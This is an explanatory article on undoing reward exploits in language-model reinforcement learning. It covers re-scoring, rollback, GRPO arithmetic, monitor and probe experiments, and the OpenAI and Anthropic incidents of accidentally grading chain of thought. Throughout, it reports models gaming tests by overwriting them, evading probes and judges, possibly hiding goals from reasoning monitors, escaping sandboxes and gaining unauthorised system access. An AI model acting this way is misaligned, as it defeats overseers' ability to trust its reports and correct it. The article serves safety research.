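# Undoing reward exploits in AI training: re-scoring, checkpoint rollback and what stays in the weights

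## Reward exploits and what a developer can undo

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. The loophole it uses is called a reward exploit. Exploits turn up in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program or a second model scores the results. Developers of large language models sometimes discover an exploit only after training has rewarded it for days or weeks, and by then the model has learned unintended behaviour. They can correct the scores, discard the affected attempts, return to a saved copy of the model, or keep the model and train the behaviour away. These remedies address different parts of the damage, and researchers have seldom compared them directly.

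### How training rewards an exploit

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe how reinforcement learning adjusts them. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or editing files. Each attempt at the task is called an episode, "rollout" or "trajectory". A grader, often a set of automated tests, scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in high-scoring episodes more likely. The task, tools, files and grader together make up the environment.

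Some widely used algorithms have the model attempt the same task many times, then adjust its weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least around 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Now suppose a coding model is asked to fix a bug. The grader runs a file of tests and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The model can edit the test file, which is in the same folder as the code. In 63 of 64 attempts, the model works on the bug and fails. In the remaining attempt, it overwrites the tests with a version that always passes. That attempt scores 1 without fixing the bug, and all the others score 0, so the update pushes the weights towards overwriting tests. The model is then slightly more likely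 to overwrite tests on the next hard task, which gives the algorithm more high-scoring examples of that behavior.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding environments, points out that training strengthens whatever satisfies the reward, whether it is an exploit or a real fix. Its list of known hacks includes deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal that means success.

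*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* studies the overwritten test in an environment where a small model, Qwen3-4B, can replace its own evaluation tests. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a project that trains software agents, models cheated without changing the tests. They found the finished fix in a repository's version history or copied working code from a leftover build folder. The developers removed the leaked answers. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals, so that a model's edits to them could no longer affect its score. Protecting the tests this way closes the loophole in the running example for future episodes, but it does not change weights that have already learned from past ones.

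Models vary widely in how often they exploit rewards. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had far less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning raised the rate but doesn't establish it, because all of the two models' later training differed.

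People use the term "reward hacking" loosely. The US standards agency NIST uses it for models that converge during training on unintended solutions with a high reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates that problem from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given in ordinary language. Re-scoring and rollback are remedies for the training problem, although people often notice it when a model cheats during testing.

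### What one overwritten test leaves behind

Suppose the developer finds the overwritten test a week later. The log shows a reward of 1 where there should be a 0, and training has changed the weights. Someone may have copied the episode into a collection of successful attempts for training other models. If the model's tools reached beyond the training machines, it may also have changed something outside them, for example by deleting a file on another company's server.

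The wrong score is the easiest thing to fix. Re-scoring means running a corrected grader on the stored episode, in this case the original tests on the code the model submitted. It works only if the developer kept that code. AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators*, a technical explainer, warns that developers cannot use a transcript or an old score to reconstruct a state that nobody captured. Thaman's benchmark keeps a full record of every command, file read and file write, then replays it through fixed rules to label exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

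A corrected score changes what the model learns only if it arrives before the weight update, and the size of the change depends on the scores of the other attempts in the group. Similarly, discarding an episode keeps it from affecting the weights only if the developer does so before the update. Discarding it later only removes it from the archive.

Once a reward exploit has changed the weights, one option is rollback, which means resuming training from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, usually stored with the internal state of the training algorithm. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The company also changed the environments before resuming, because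 otherwise the model would have trained under the same incentives and could easily have learned the same behavior again.

The alternative is to correct the model in place by keeping the current weights, repairing the reward and continuing training. This keeps everything useful the model has learned since the exploit began, but relies on further training to make it unlearn the exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar case that went badly. OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, eventually gaining administrator control. OpenAI revoked that access, patched the holes and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to use the same system to pass messages. The case suggests that models can keep looking for holes after their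 environment is patched. However, there was no rolled-back copy for comparison, so it is unknown whether an earlier checkpoint would have behaved better.

Rewarding an exploit can also leave much broader misbehavior in the weights. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that its staff knew were hackable. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer where it was supposed to work), attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training, which did not misbehave to the same degree. A rollback would restore roughly that earlier model, so the comparison is encouraging for rollback, at least where a developer knows which training to remove.

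Contaminated data is harder to notice because it is stored outside the model. Barber and Denain note that developers reuse successful episodes as examples for a model to imitate, and an episode in which the model overwrote a test counts as successful until someone checks it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 episodes from a set that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the submitted patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. Some of these patches may be honest mistakes that weak tests missed, but a model that imitates them still learns from wrong answers.

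Rolling back a model does not change a dataset that already contains its outputs. The developer has to find the bad episodes and discard them, if possible before the next model trains on them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about goblins, and outputs containing them ended up in later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A habit of overwriting tests could spread to later models in the same way.

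None of these remedies can undo changes in the outside world. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during evaluations, not training, but the same limit applies to both. Loading an older checkpoint would not have repaired anything on the machines the models had entered.

### Replaying history

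Up to that boundary, the developer has an advantage that victims of most digital accidents lack. It owns the grader, the logs and the saved weights, so it can return to an earlier checkpoint, lock the test file and repeat the training from there. It can also keep both versions of the model and compare them. A company whose customer records have been stolen can rebuild its servers and change its passwords, but the thief still has the records.

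How well a developer can return to an earlier point in training depends on what was saved. AI Engineer gives an example from the physics simulator MuJoCo, where putting every object back in its old position is not enough to reproduce the motion that followed, because the solver carries hidden values from one step to the next. Training algorithms also carry values forward, so a run resumed from a checkpoint of the weights alone may not continue as the original did.

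The developer also has to know how far back to roll the model. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. When a developer finds the problem that late, a checkpoint from before the reward hacking began may also predate most of what the model has usefully learned. A developer that has released the weights for anyone to download cannot roll back other people's copies.

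### Reward hacking and reward seeking

A rollback or corrective training may stop a model from overwriting tests, but the developer will still want to know why it stopped. The answer depends on the difference between what a model does and how it chooses what to do. Reward hacking is earning reward by an unintended route, while reward seeking is choosing actions, whatever they turn out to be, by reasoning about what the grader will reward.

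Reward hacking and reasoning about a grader can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests "skip", which hacks the reward without any thought of a grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a model notices that it could write code that merely produces the answers the tests expect, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and so solves the problem properly. The model has done nothing wrong, and a developer who looked only at its code would find no problem.

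Learning to hack rewards can still make a model more of a reward seeker, though how much seems to depend on the model and on how thoroughly it took up the hacking. Højmark and colleagues measure reward seeking by training two copies of a model on two different sets of invented documents, one for each copy. In one set, graders prefer one coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The difference between the copies, in percentage points, shows how far the model's style follows the grader. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacks raised this gap from 33 to 86 points for one pair of styles. Similar training changed it far less in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

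This matters for correction because a model penalised for overwriting tests may learn to leave tests alone, or it may learn to expect that graders check for overwritten tests. Its behaviour is the same in both cases wherever graders do check. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may therefore change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its preferences. Whether reward seekers are harder to correct is unsettled. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the same research project, lists this question first and says the concern is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to achieve something else later.

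Each remedy should be judged by whether it removes the disposition, meaning the tendency held in the weights, or only its visible use. The visible use can easily stop while the disposition remains. In one of Thaman's runs, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log, found a file of ready-made answers meant for the grader, and copied them. When it could not reach that file, the same model did the work honestly, though its weights had not changed. Thaman also found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks used more of them on harder versions, so a clean record on easy work is weak evidence that a model lacks the disposition.

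Rollback discards the weights learned after a checkpoint, so it can fully remove a disposition only if the disposition formed after that checkpoint. A developer may be able to date the start of a particular trick, such as overwriting tests, but reward seeking may have no clear starting point. In a training run of o3 without safety training, Højmark and colleagues found that the model's tendency to side with the grader trended upward from the early checkpoints to the late ones. If that pattern is typical, going back three days would undo only the increase from those three days.

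## Re-scoring or discarding stored episodes

Re-scoring or discarding episodes changes only which scores the training algorithm receives. The effect depends on how the algorithm turns scores into weight changes and on whether it has already used the faulty scores.

### From scores to weight changes

The common algorithms for training language models are policy-gradient methods, "policy" being the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions. For each attempt, the algorithm works out which small change to the weights would make that attempt more probable. It multiplies the change by a number called the advantage, then averages over all attempts:

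change in weights = η × average of [ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) ]

Here x is the task, yᵢ is one attempt at it, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces that attempt. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and η sets the step size. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

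Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one of the algorithms that compare many attempts at the same task. It computes the advantage like this:

Aᵢ = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a coding model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Two fix it honestly, two overwrite the tests, and four fail. The faulty grader gives 1 to the four that pass and 0 to the rest, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1, so the update strengthens overwriting tests as much as fixing bugs.

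A corrected grader passes only the two honest fixes. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so the honest fixes get +1.73 and the other six attempts get −0.58. If the developer discards the exploits instead, six attempts remain, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The honest fixes then get +1.41 and the failures get −0.71, while the exploits have no effect on the weights. The last column of the table shows a harsher correction, in which an exploit scores −1, below an honest failure.

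| Attempts | Faulty grader | Exploits re-scored as 0 | Exploits discarded | Exploits re-scored as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest passes | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| 2 exploits | +1.00 | −0.58 | no update | −1.41 |
| 4 failures | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 | 0.00 |

Re-scoring therefore pushes the model away from the exploit, whereas discarding only stops rewarding it. The algorithm also has to remove the discarded attempts from the group before it computes the mean. If it removes them afterwards, the honest passes stay at +1 and the failures at −1, because the exploits have already raised the mean.

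Advantages depend only on differences between rewards within a group. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, points out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. This limits what re-scoring can do when exploits are rare. In the earlier example of 64 attempts, the exploit is the only pass, so it gets an advantage of about +7.9. Re-scoring it as 0 makes all 64 scores identical, so the group produces no update. Training then neither reinforces the exploit nor discourages it. To discourage it, the developer has to score it below an honest failure.

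Random grading mistakes do much less harm than exploits. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with a grader that was wrong at random 10% of the time. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from an accurate grader. With a grader that checked only the format of the answer, the runs achieved 30% and 16%. An exploit is more like the format check, since it earns undeserved reward every time and the model can learn to rely on it. A developer with limited time for re-scoring should probably look for systematic errors before random ones.

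### Correcting scores before the update

The best evidence on corrections that arrive in time comes from the coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can replace its own tests. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained the model there on 992 medium and hard programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer, but not that the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, Qwen3-4B did or attempted this in 0.09% of its answers. With no countermeasure, the model found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps. The trained models exploited it in 79% of their answers on test problems, and in another 14% they replaced the tests but also solved the problem correctly.

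The experiments compared two ways of handling answers that a monitor flagged as exploits. One was a penalty of 3 points, the same amount a correct answer earned. A penalized exploit kept only the half point for properly formatted code, as most honest failures did, so penalizing a correctly flagged exploit amounts to re-scoring it as a failure. The other was screening, which discarded flagged answers before the training update.

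There were four kinds of monitor. The first ran the real tests, so its verdicts were correct. The second randomly replaced some of those correct verdicts with wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy to 90% or 70%. The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and the fourth was a language model acting as judge.

With the perfect monitor, penalties reduced reward hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Some hacking remained under screening because it discarded only answers that passed fake tests and failed the real ones. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests stayed in training and kept their reward, so the model continued to write a run_tests() function more and more often. Models trained with either correction were also better at programming than models trained in an environment without the loophole. *Steering RL Training*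 does not explain why.

Penalties outperformed screening by a wider margin when the monitors were imperfect. Reward hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. The judge was right about exploits only about half the time during training. Penalties based on it still gave some protection, but two of its three screening runs learned to hack. Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of which monitor would work. Penalties from the probe, which was about 80% accurate, eliminated hacking, but one of the three runs with penalties from the 90% accurate monitor learned to hack.

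With equally accurate monitors, screening out flagged answers left the model's coding score about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalizing them did. This is probably because a mistaken penalty teaches the model to avoid innocent code, while mistaken screening only discards a usable answer. Screening out too many answers is also dangerous. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of them, and the few exploits it missed then dominated the updates.

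One of the failed penalty runs shows why a corrected grader has to be either very accurate or harsh. Its monitor missed one exploit in ten. A caught exploit kept 0.5 points and a missed one earned 3.5, so exploits averaged 0.8 points (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5). An honest failure earned 0.5, so on a problem the model could not solve, cheating still earned more on average. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would have lowered the average for exploits to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged answers more severely.

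Most conditions in these experiments had only three runs, and a larger follow-up complicates the ranking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten runs per condition and trained for twice as long. Its main monitors also had less information about the exploit. The earlier probe was trained on examples of this exploit, while the new one was trained on general examples of deception, and the judge's instructions did not mention the loophole. In a check before training, the new probe caught 51% of exploits and the judge 67%. In most runs with penalties from these monitors, the model still learned to hack.

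The models also became better at getting past the monitors. In runs with the judge, the share of exploits followed by a written explanation of the code rose to 29%, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. In runs with the probe, models first favored exploits that the probe had always missed. Later, their internal activations shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower. Screening with the probe prevented this shift, though models in some runs still used exploits that it missed. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe. Screening brought no benefit with the judge.

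Another of their experiments resembles the situation of a developer who has just discovered an exploit. They trained a new probe on answers from three runs that had learned to overwrite tests. They then repeated those runs from the start with the new probe as the monitor, and none learned to hack. In seven further runs with the training problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the models' activations shifted about as much as they had under the general probe. So stored exploits can help protect a repeated run even if the developer never trains the model on them again.

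Filtering can also start before reinforcement learning does. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, researchers removed exploits from the examples a model imitated at the start. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalties during reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20%, and both methods preserved the model's legitimate skill. Such filtering isn't guaranteed to prevent hacking, since models can sometimes learn exploits even from correctly labelled data.

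### Why a late correction does not reverse the update

All these corrections reached the algorithm before it changed the weights. Correcting a score after that changes only the log. Developers can still use the corrected scores to measure how much damage the faulty ones did, as OpenAI did after accidentally grading its models' reasoning. To change the model, they have to train it again on the corrected episodes.

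That second round of training only partly cancels the first. In the example of eight attempts, the exploits first received +1 and now receive −0.58. Even if the weights have barely moved in between, the total is +0.42, so the two rounds together still reinforce the exploit. To get the result that correct scores would have produced, the developer would have to apply the corrected advantages minus the original ones, which is −1.58 for the exploits, +0.73 for the honest passes and +0.42 for the failures.

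Applying that difference would work only at the original weights, because after the update the direction that makes an attempt more or less probable is no longer quite the same. The changed model has also produced new episodes, probably with more exploits among them, and learned from those too, so correcting one old batch doesn't correct the later ones.

The optimizer, the part of the algorithm that computes each weight update, adds a further complication because earlier gradients (the directions computed from each batch) affect later steps. Wong and colleagues used AdamW, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. With their settings, each new gradient makes up a tenth of the average and then fades, so about a third of a faulty gradient's push is still to come ten steps later. AdamW also rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so doubling every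 correction would not move the weights twice as far.

Old episodes have another problem, which is that the current model did not produce them. The policy-gradient formula assumes that attempts appear as often as the current model would make them. To reuse older attempts, the algorithm weights each one by an importance ratio:

importance ratio = probability of the attempt under the current model / probability under the model that produced it

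If the old model overwrote the tests in a particular way once in 64 attempts and the current one does so once in four, each stored example has to count 16 times. To calculate this weight, the developer needs the old model's probabilities, either from the log or from the old checkpoint. The ratio of new to old probability can also become very large. If the current model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability 1% higher, the ratio for an answer of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

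GRPO usually weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the old model that produced it, and clips this ratio to limit the token's influence. With the usual settings, it stops encouraging a token that has become 20% more probable and stops discouraging one that has become 20% less probable. In a re-scored archive, clipping would remove many tokens in the honest passes and the failures, because training has already moved them in the right direction. The exploits have become more probable and now have negative advantages, and the standard rule does not clip that combination. The corrected batch would thus affect the model quite differently than if it had been used when the old model produced it.

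### Relabelling a robot's memory

Some other kinds of reinforcement learning routinely re-score old episodes. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated robots from a teacher's choices between pairs of short clips. A reward model learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The algorithm stored the robot's past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly drew examples from it. Each time new choices changed the reward model, the algorithm re-scored everything in the buffer.

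Relabelling works there because the algorithm reuses stored examples many times. It uses them to train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow each action. The critic can learn from any stored action, whichever version of the robot took it. An outdated label would distort its estimates each time the example was reused, so correcting the label affects all later training on that example. When Lee and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance significantly.

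They also report that a simulated walker trained on a hand-written reward got the maximum score while using only one leg, whereas a walker trained on 200 human choices used both. This shows that a better reward can prevent an exploit. It does not show that relabelling can remove an exploit the walker has already learned, because the second walker had never learned to hop.

Language-model training has much less to relabel. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as "overwhelmingly on-policy", which means that training uses fresh episodes for a few steps and then discards them. GRPO also has no critic to correct. By the time anyone notices an exploit, the affected episodes have usually already changed the model's weights. But a repaired grader takes effect with the next batch, because there is no buffer of old labels.

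Some newer systems generate episodes and update the model in parallel, so finished episodes may wait while the weights change. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes systems that collect such episodes in a pool. This could give a developer a little more time to re-score or remove them before the model learns from them, but the pool holds only recent episodes, so it would not help with an exploit that began weeks ago.

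### What old episodes are still good for

Generating episodes is expensive, so researchers have been looking for ways to reuse them. Their studies kept the original scores, but the results suggest how far a developer could rely on a re-scored archive.

Slightly old episodes seem usable. Hou let the data fall up to 32 updates behind the model. Training with clipped ratios lost no measurable accuracy, while ignoring the age of the data or leaving the ratios unclipped lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. But *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that a larger model's accuracy fell with every algorithm as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, got better results than ordinary GRPO by removing episodes above a certain age and always mixing the rest with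 fresh ones.

Re-scoring could make stored episodes harder to reuse, because it turns exploits from good examples into bad ones. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traced training collapses to tokens that had negative advantages and that the current model had become unlikely to produce. If a model has mostly stopped overwriting tests, its old exploits will contain such tokens once a developer re-scores them. Discarding the exploits would be safer, though nobody appears to have tested this case.

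A developer could also try returning to the original model and replaying the whole archive with corrected scores. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, tested an easier version, with the scores unchanged. They trained a model on the same episodes, in the same order and with the same algorithm, as in the original run. Its accuracy on a mathematics test improved at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. With importance ratios, its accuracy kept up with the original run's until about step 600, then dropped sharply.

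They blame the instability on subtracting the average reward. This does no harm on average while the model learns from its own attempts. But once the model being trained on replayed episodes differs even slightly from the one that produced them, the subtraction pushes the two further apart. Corrected scores are meant to make the models differ, so replaying a re-scored archive would probably be even less stable. Mixing in fresh episodes may help. *RLEP* (2025) restarted training from scratch with a mixture of new attempts and stored ones from a fully trained model, and learning went faster. After a rollback, a developer could try mixing new attempts with episodes from the discarded training that contain no exploits.

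Sheng and colleagues did find a stable way to use the archive by training the model to imitate every stored attempt, right or wrong. Imitating the batches in order reproduced almost the entire course of the original training. Qwen3-1.7B came within one percentage point of the original run's final result on three sets of tests after repeatedly imitating only the last of 1,000 batches, while a smaller model needed about the last 50. Their experiments did not involve reward exploits, but the method would presumably copy those as well. Re-scoring the archive would make no difference, because this kind of imitation ignores scores. The developer would have to find the exploits and delete them, and if the developer missed even one late batch, that might be enough to bring the habit back.

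## OpenAI's accidental grading of model reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI used re-scoring to measure damage after discovering that graders for several of its released models had been given the models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and OpenAI had a policy against using it in rewards.

Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In 2025, OpenAI described a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning and actions and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent discovered two exploits that affected nearly all its environments. If a grader also sees the reasoning and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it is about to overwrite a test, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the test alone or by overwriting it without saying so. If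 it learns to hide the overwriting, the exploit continues and the developer loses the clearest sign of it.

This was a defect in the reward process, and the models had not found a loophole. But repairing it poses the same problem, because by the time OpenAI noticed, the scores had already changed the weights of models that people were using.

### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI found the error when it scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of grading. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news post, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, several GPT-5 Instant models and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. In each case, a relatively small fraction of episodes was affected. The newer GPT-5.5 was unaffected.

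The fullest outside assessment is Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's findings and discussed them with OpenAI staff. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, though Redwood could not tell whether that covered all the model's reinforcement learning or only one part.

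OpenAI first compared a grader that could read the chain of thought with one that could not, to check whether seeing the reasoning had changed the scores. Small differences in a grader's instructions also change some verdicts, so OpenAI compared the grader without access with versions of itself that had slightly different prompts. Access to the reasoning made no more difference than the change of prompt.

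The next check used a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect particular things about a model's behaviour, in this case by reading its reasoning. The score is the share of bad episodes the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good episodes it passes. A monitor that flags 80% of bad episodes and passes 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it passes nothing. OpenAI has released datasets and code for the tests behind the score for other developers to use, although some tests rely on private data.

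The monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, so a large loss of monitorability is unlikely. But the models were also learning from other episodes at the same time, which could have hidden a smaller loss. To address this, OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

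OpenAI also ran experiments to measure how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. It graded chains of thought for properties such as how confident they sounded, and in several experiments the training was not enough to change those properties. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more episodes than the accidental grading had affected in any released model.

### An effect too small to detect

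Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is mainly about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect but large enough to matter over a very long training run.

The comparison of graders does not rule out such an effect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might plausibly disagree on 3% of episodes just because their prompts differ, and OpenAI could easily have missed a further 1% of disagreements caused by the reasoning.

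Redwood gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions in its reasoning that it has a misaligned goal of gaining power. The grader gives those episodes a worse score and treats all the others normally. The share of training that discourages such admissions is then:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 15 episodes in a million. Redwood's review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. During training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The graders would disagree about only one affected episode in a thousand, and the monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning had not changed.

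Whether 15 episodes in a million could do this depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case about 150 million would have come from episodes that discouraged admissions. Small experiments have changed models' behaviour with no more than that. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models to exceed a word limit stated in the prompt, and by the end the models did so every time. Each run took 120 training steps and, according to the reported settings, used at most about 126 million tokens. The comparison is rough, because those models were smaller and every episode rewarded the same behaviour.

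Redwood's argument also assumes that the effect of weak pressure accumulates in proportion to its strength. If the reasoning has one ten-thousandth as much influence on the reward, the model needs ten thousand times as many episodes to change by the same amount. This proportionality follows from the policy-gradient formula when the steps are small, since each weight change is proportional to the advantage. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but says the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

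OpenAI's experiments on pressure answer this argument most directly. Redwood found them compelling for the properties they covered, but a model might learn to drop a rare admission much faster or slower than it learns to sound confident. Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the one in the example. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

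The reviewer also estimated only about a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to hide power-seeking goals or other worrying things. Even if it had, a monitor would probably notice if a model tried to do something harmful, because the model's reasoning about the action would reveal it. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its outputs might develop the same problem.

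OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but some of its claims still rest on evidence it did not share. How convincing the case is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts the company. The reviewer found the case very reasonable if the missing details were favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had chosen its evidence to reassure people.

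### Anthropic's larger exposure

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar mistake. A technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected environments covered graphical computer interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

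This share is about five times the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that doesn't mean the pressure was five times as strong. Code that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is. A preference model could well give a lower score to an episode in which the model writes that it is going to cheat.

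Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In episodes with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The accidental grading may have contributed, but Mythos Preview had also learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models and was more capable in general. A version trained without the error would help separate these causes.

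Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for letting graders see its models' reasoning more than once. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the Opus 4.6 error, but accepts that the company's safety case did not rely much on chains of thought, so the mistakes may not be typical of its safety work. The post praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem, before OpenAI disclosed its own error.

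Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have set up a check that would usually catch faulty environments before training in about two weeks. One method is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that none of the 100 do is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss the earlier error about 99% of the time because that error was rare.

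Another method is to change only the chain of thought in an episode and score the episode again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader is using the reasoning. A developer can automate this test and run it on many environments, so it takes little effort to use re-scoring this way before any damage has occurred.

### Reasoning that changes without being graded

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if graders never see it. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that other parts of training affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did. One example is spillover, in which rewards for a model's outputs also change how it reasons.

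In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the graders saw only the outputs. The models learned to exceed word limits, to favour one company's answers when judging text, and to write code that passed some tests but failed others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the episodes with exploits. Some models wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced answers up to three times too long. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about what the prompt asks for, while training teaches it to do whatever earns reward. A reward exploit can therefore become harder to find even when nobody penalises the model for admitting it.

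*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) examines the two influences separately. When training rewarded only task success, reasoning became harder to monitor in two of the paper's three environments. Adding a reward for getting past a monitor made the problem worse in all three. Small technical choices may also matter, such as whether to use a KL penalty, a common reward term that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two models that learned to exploit a coding environment, one trained with the penalty and one without. Only the model trained with the penalty produced reasoning that no longer matched its actions. Each kind of training was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

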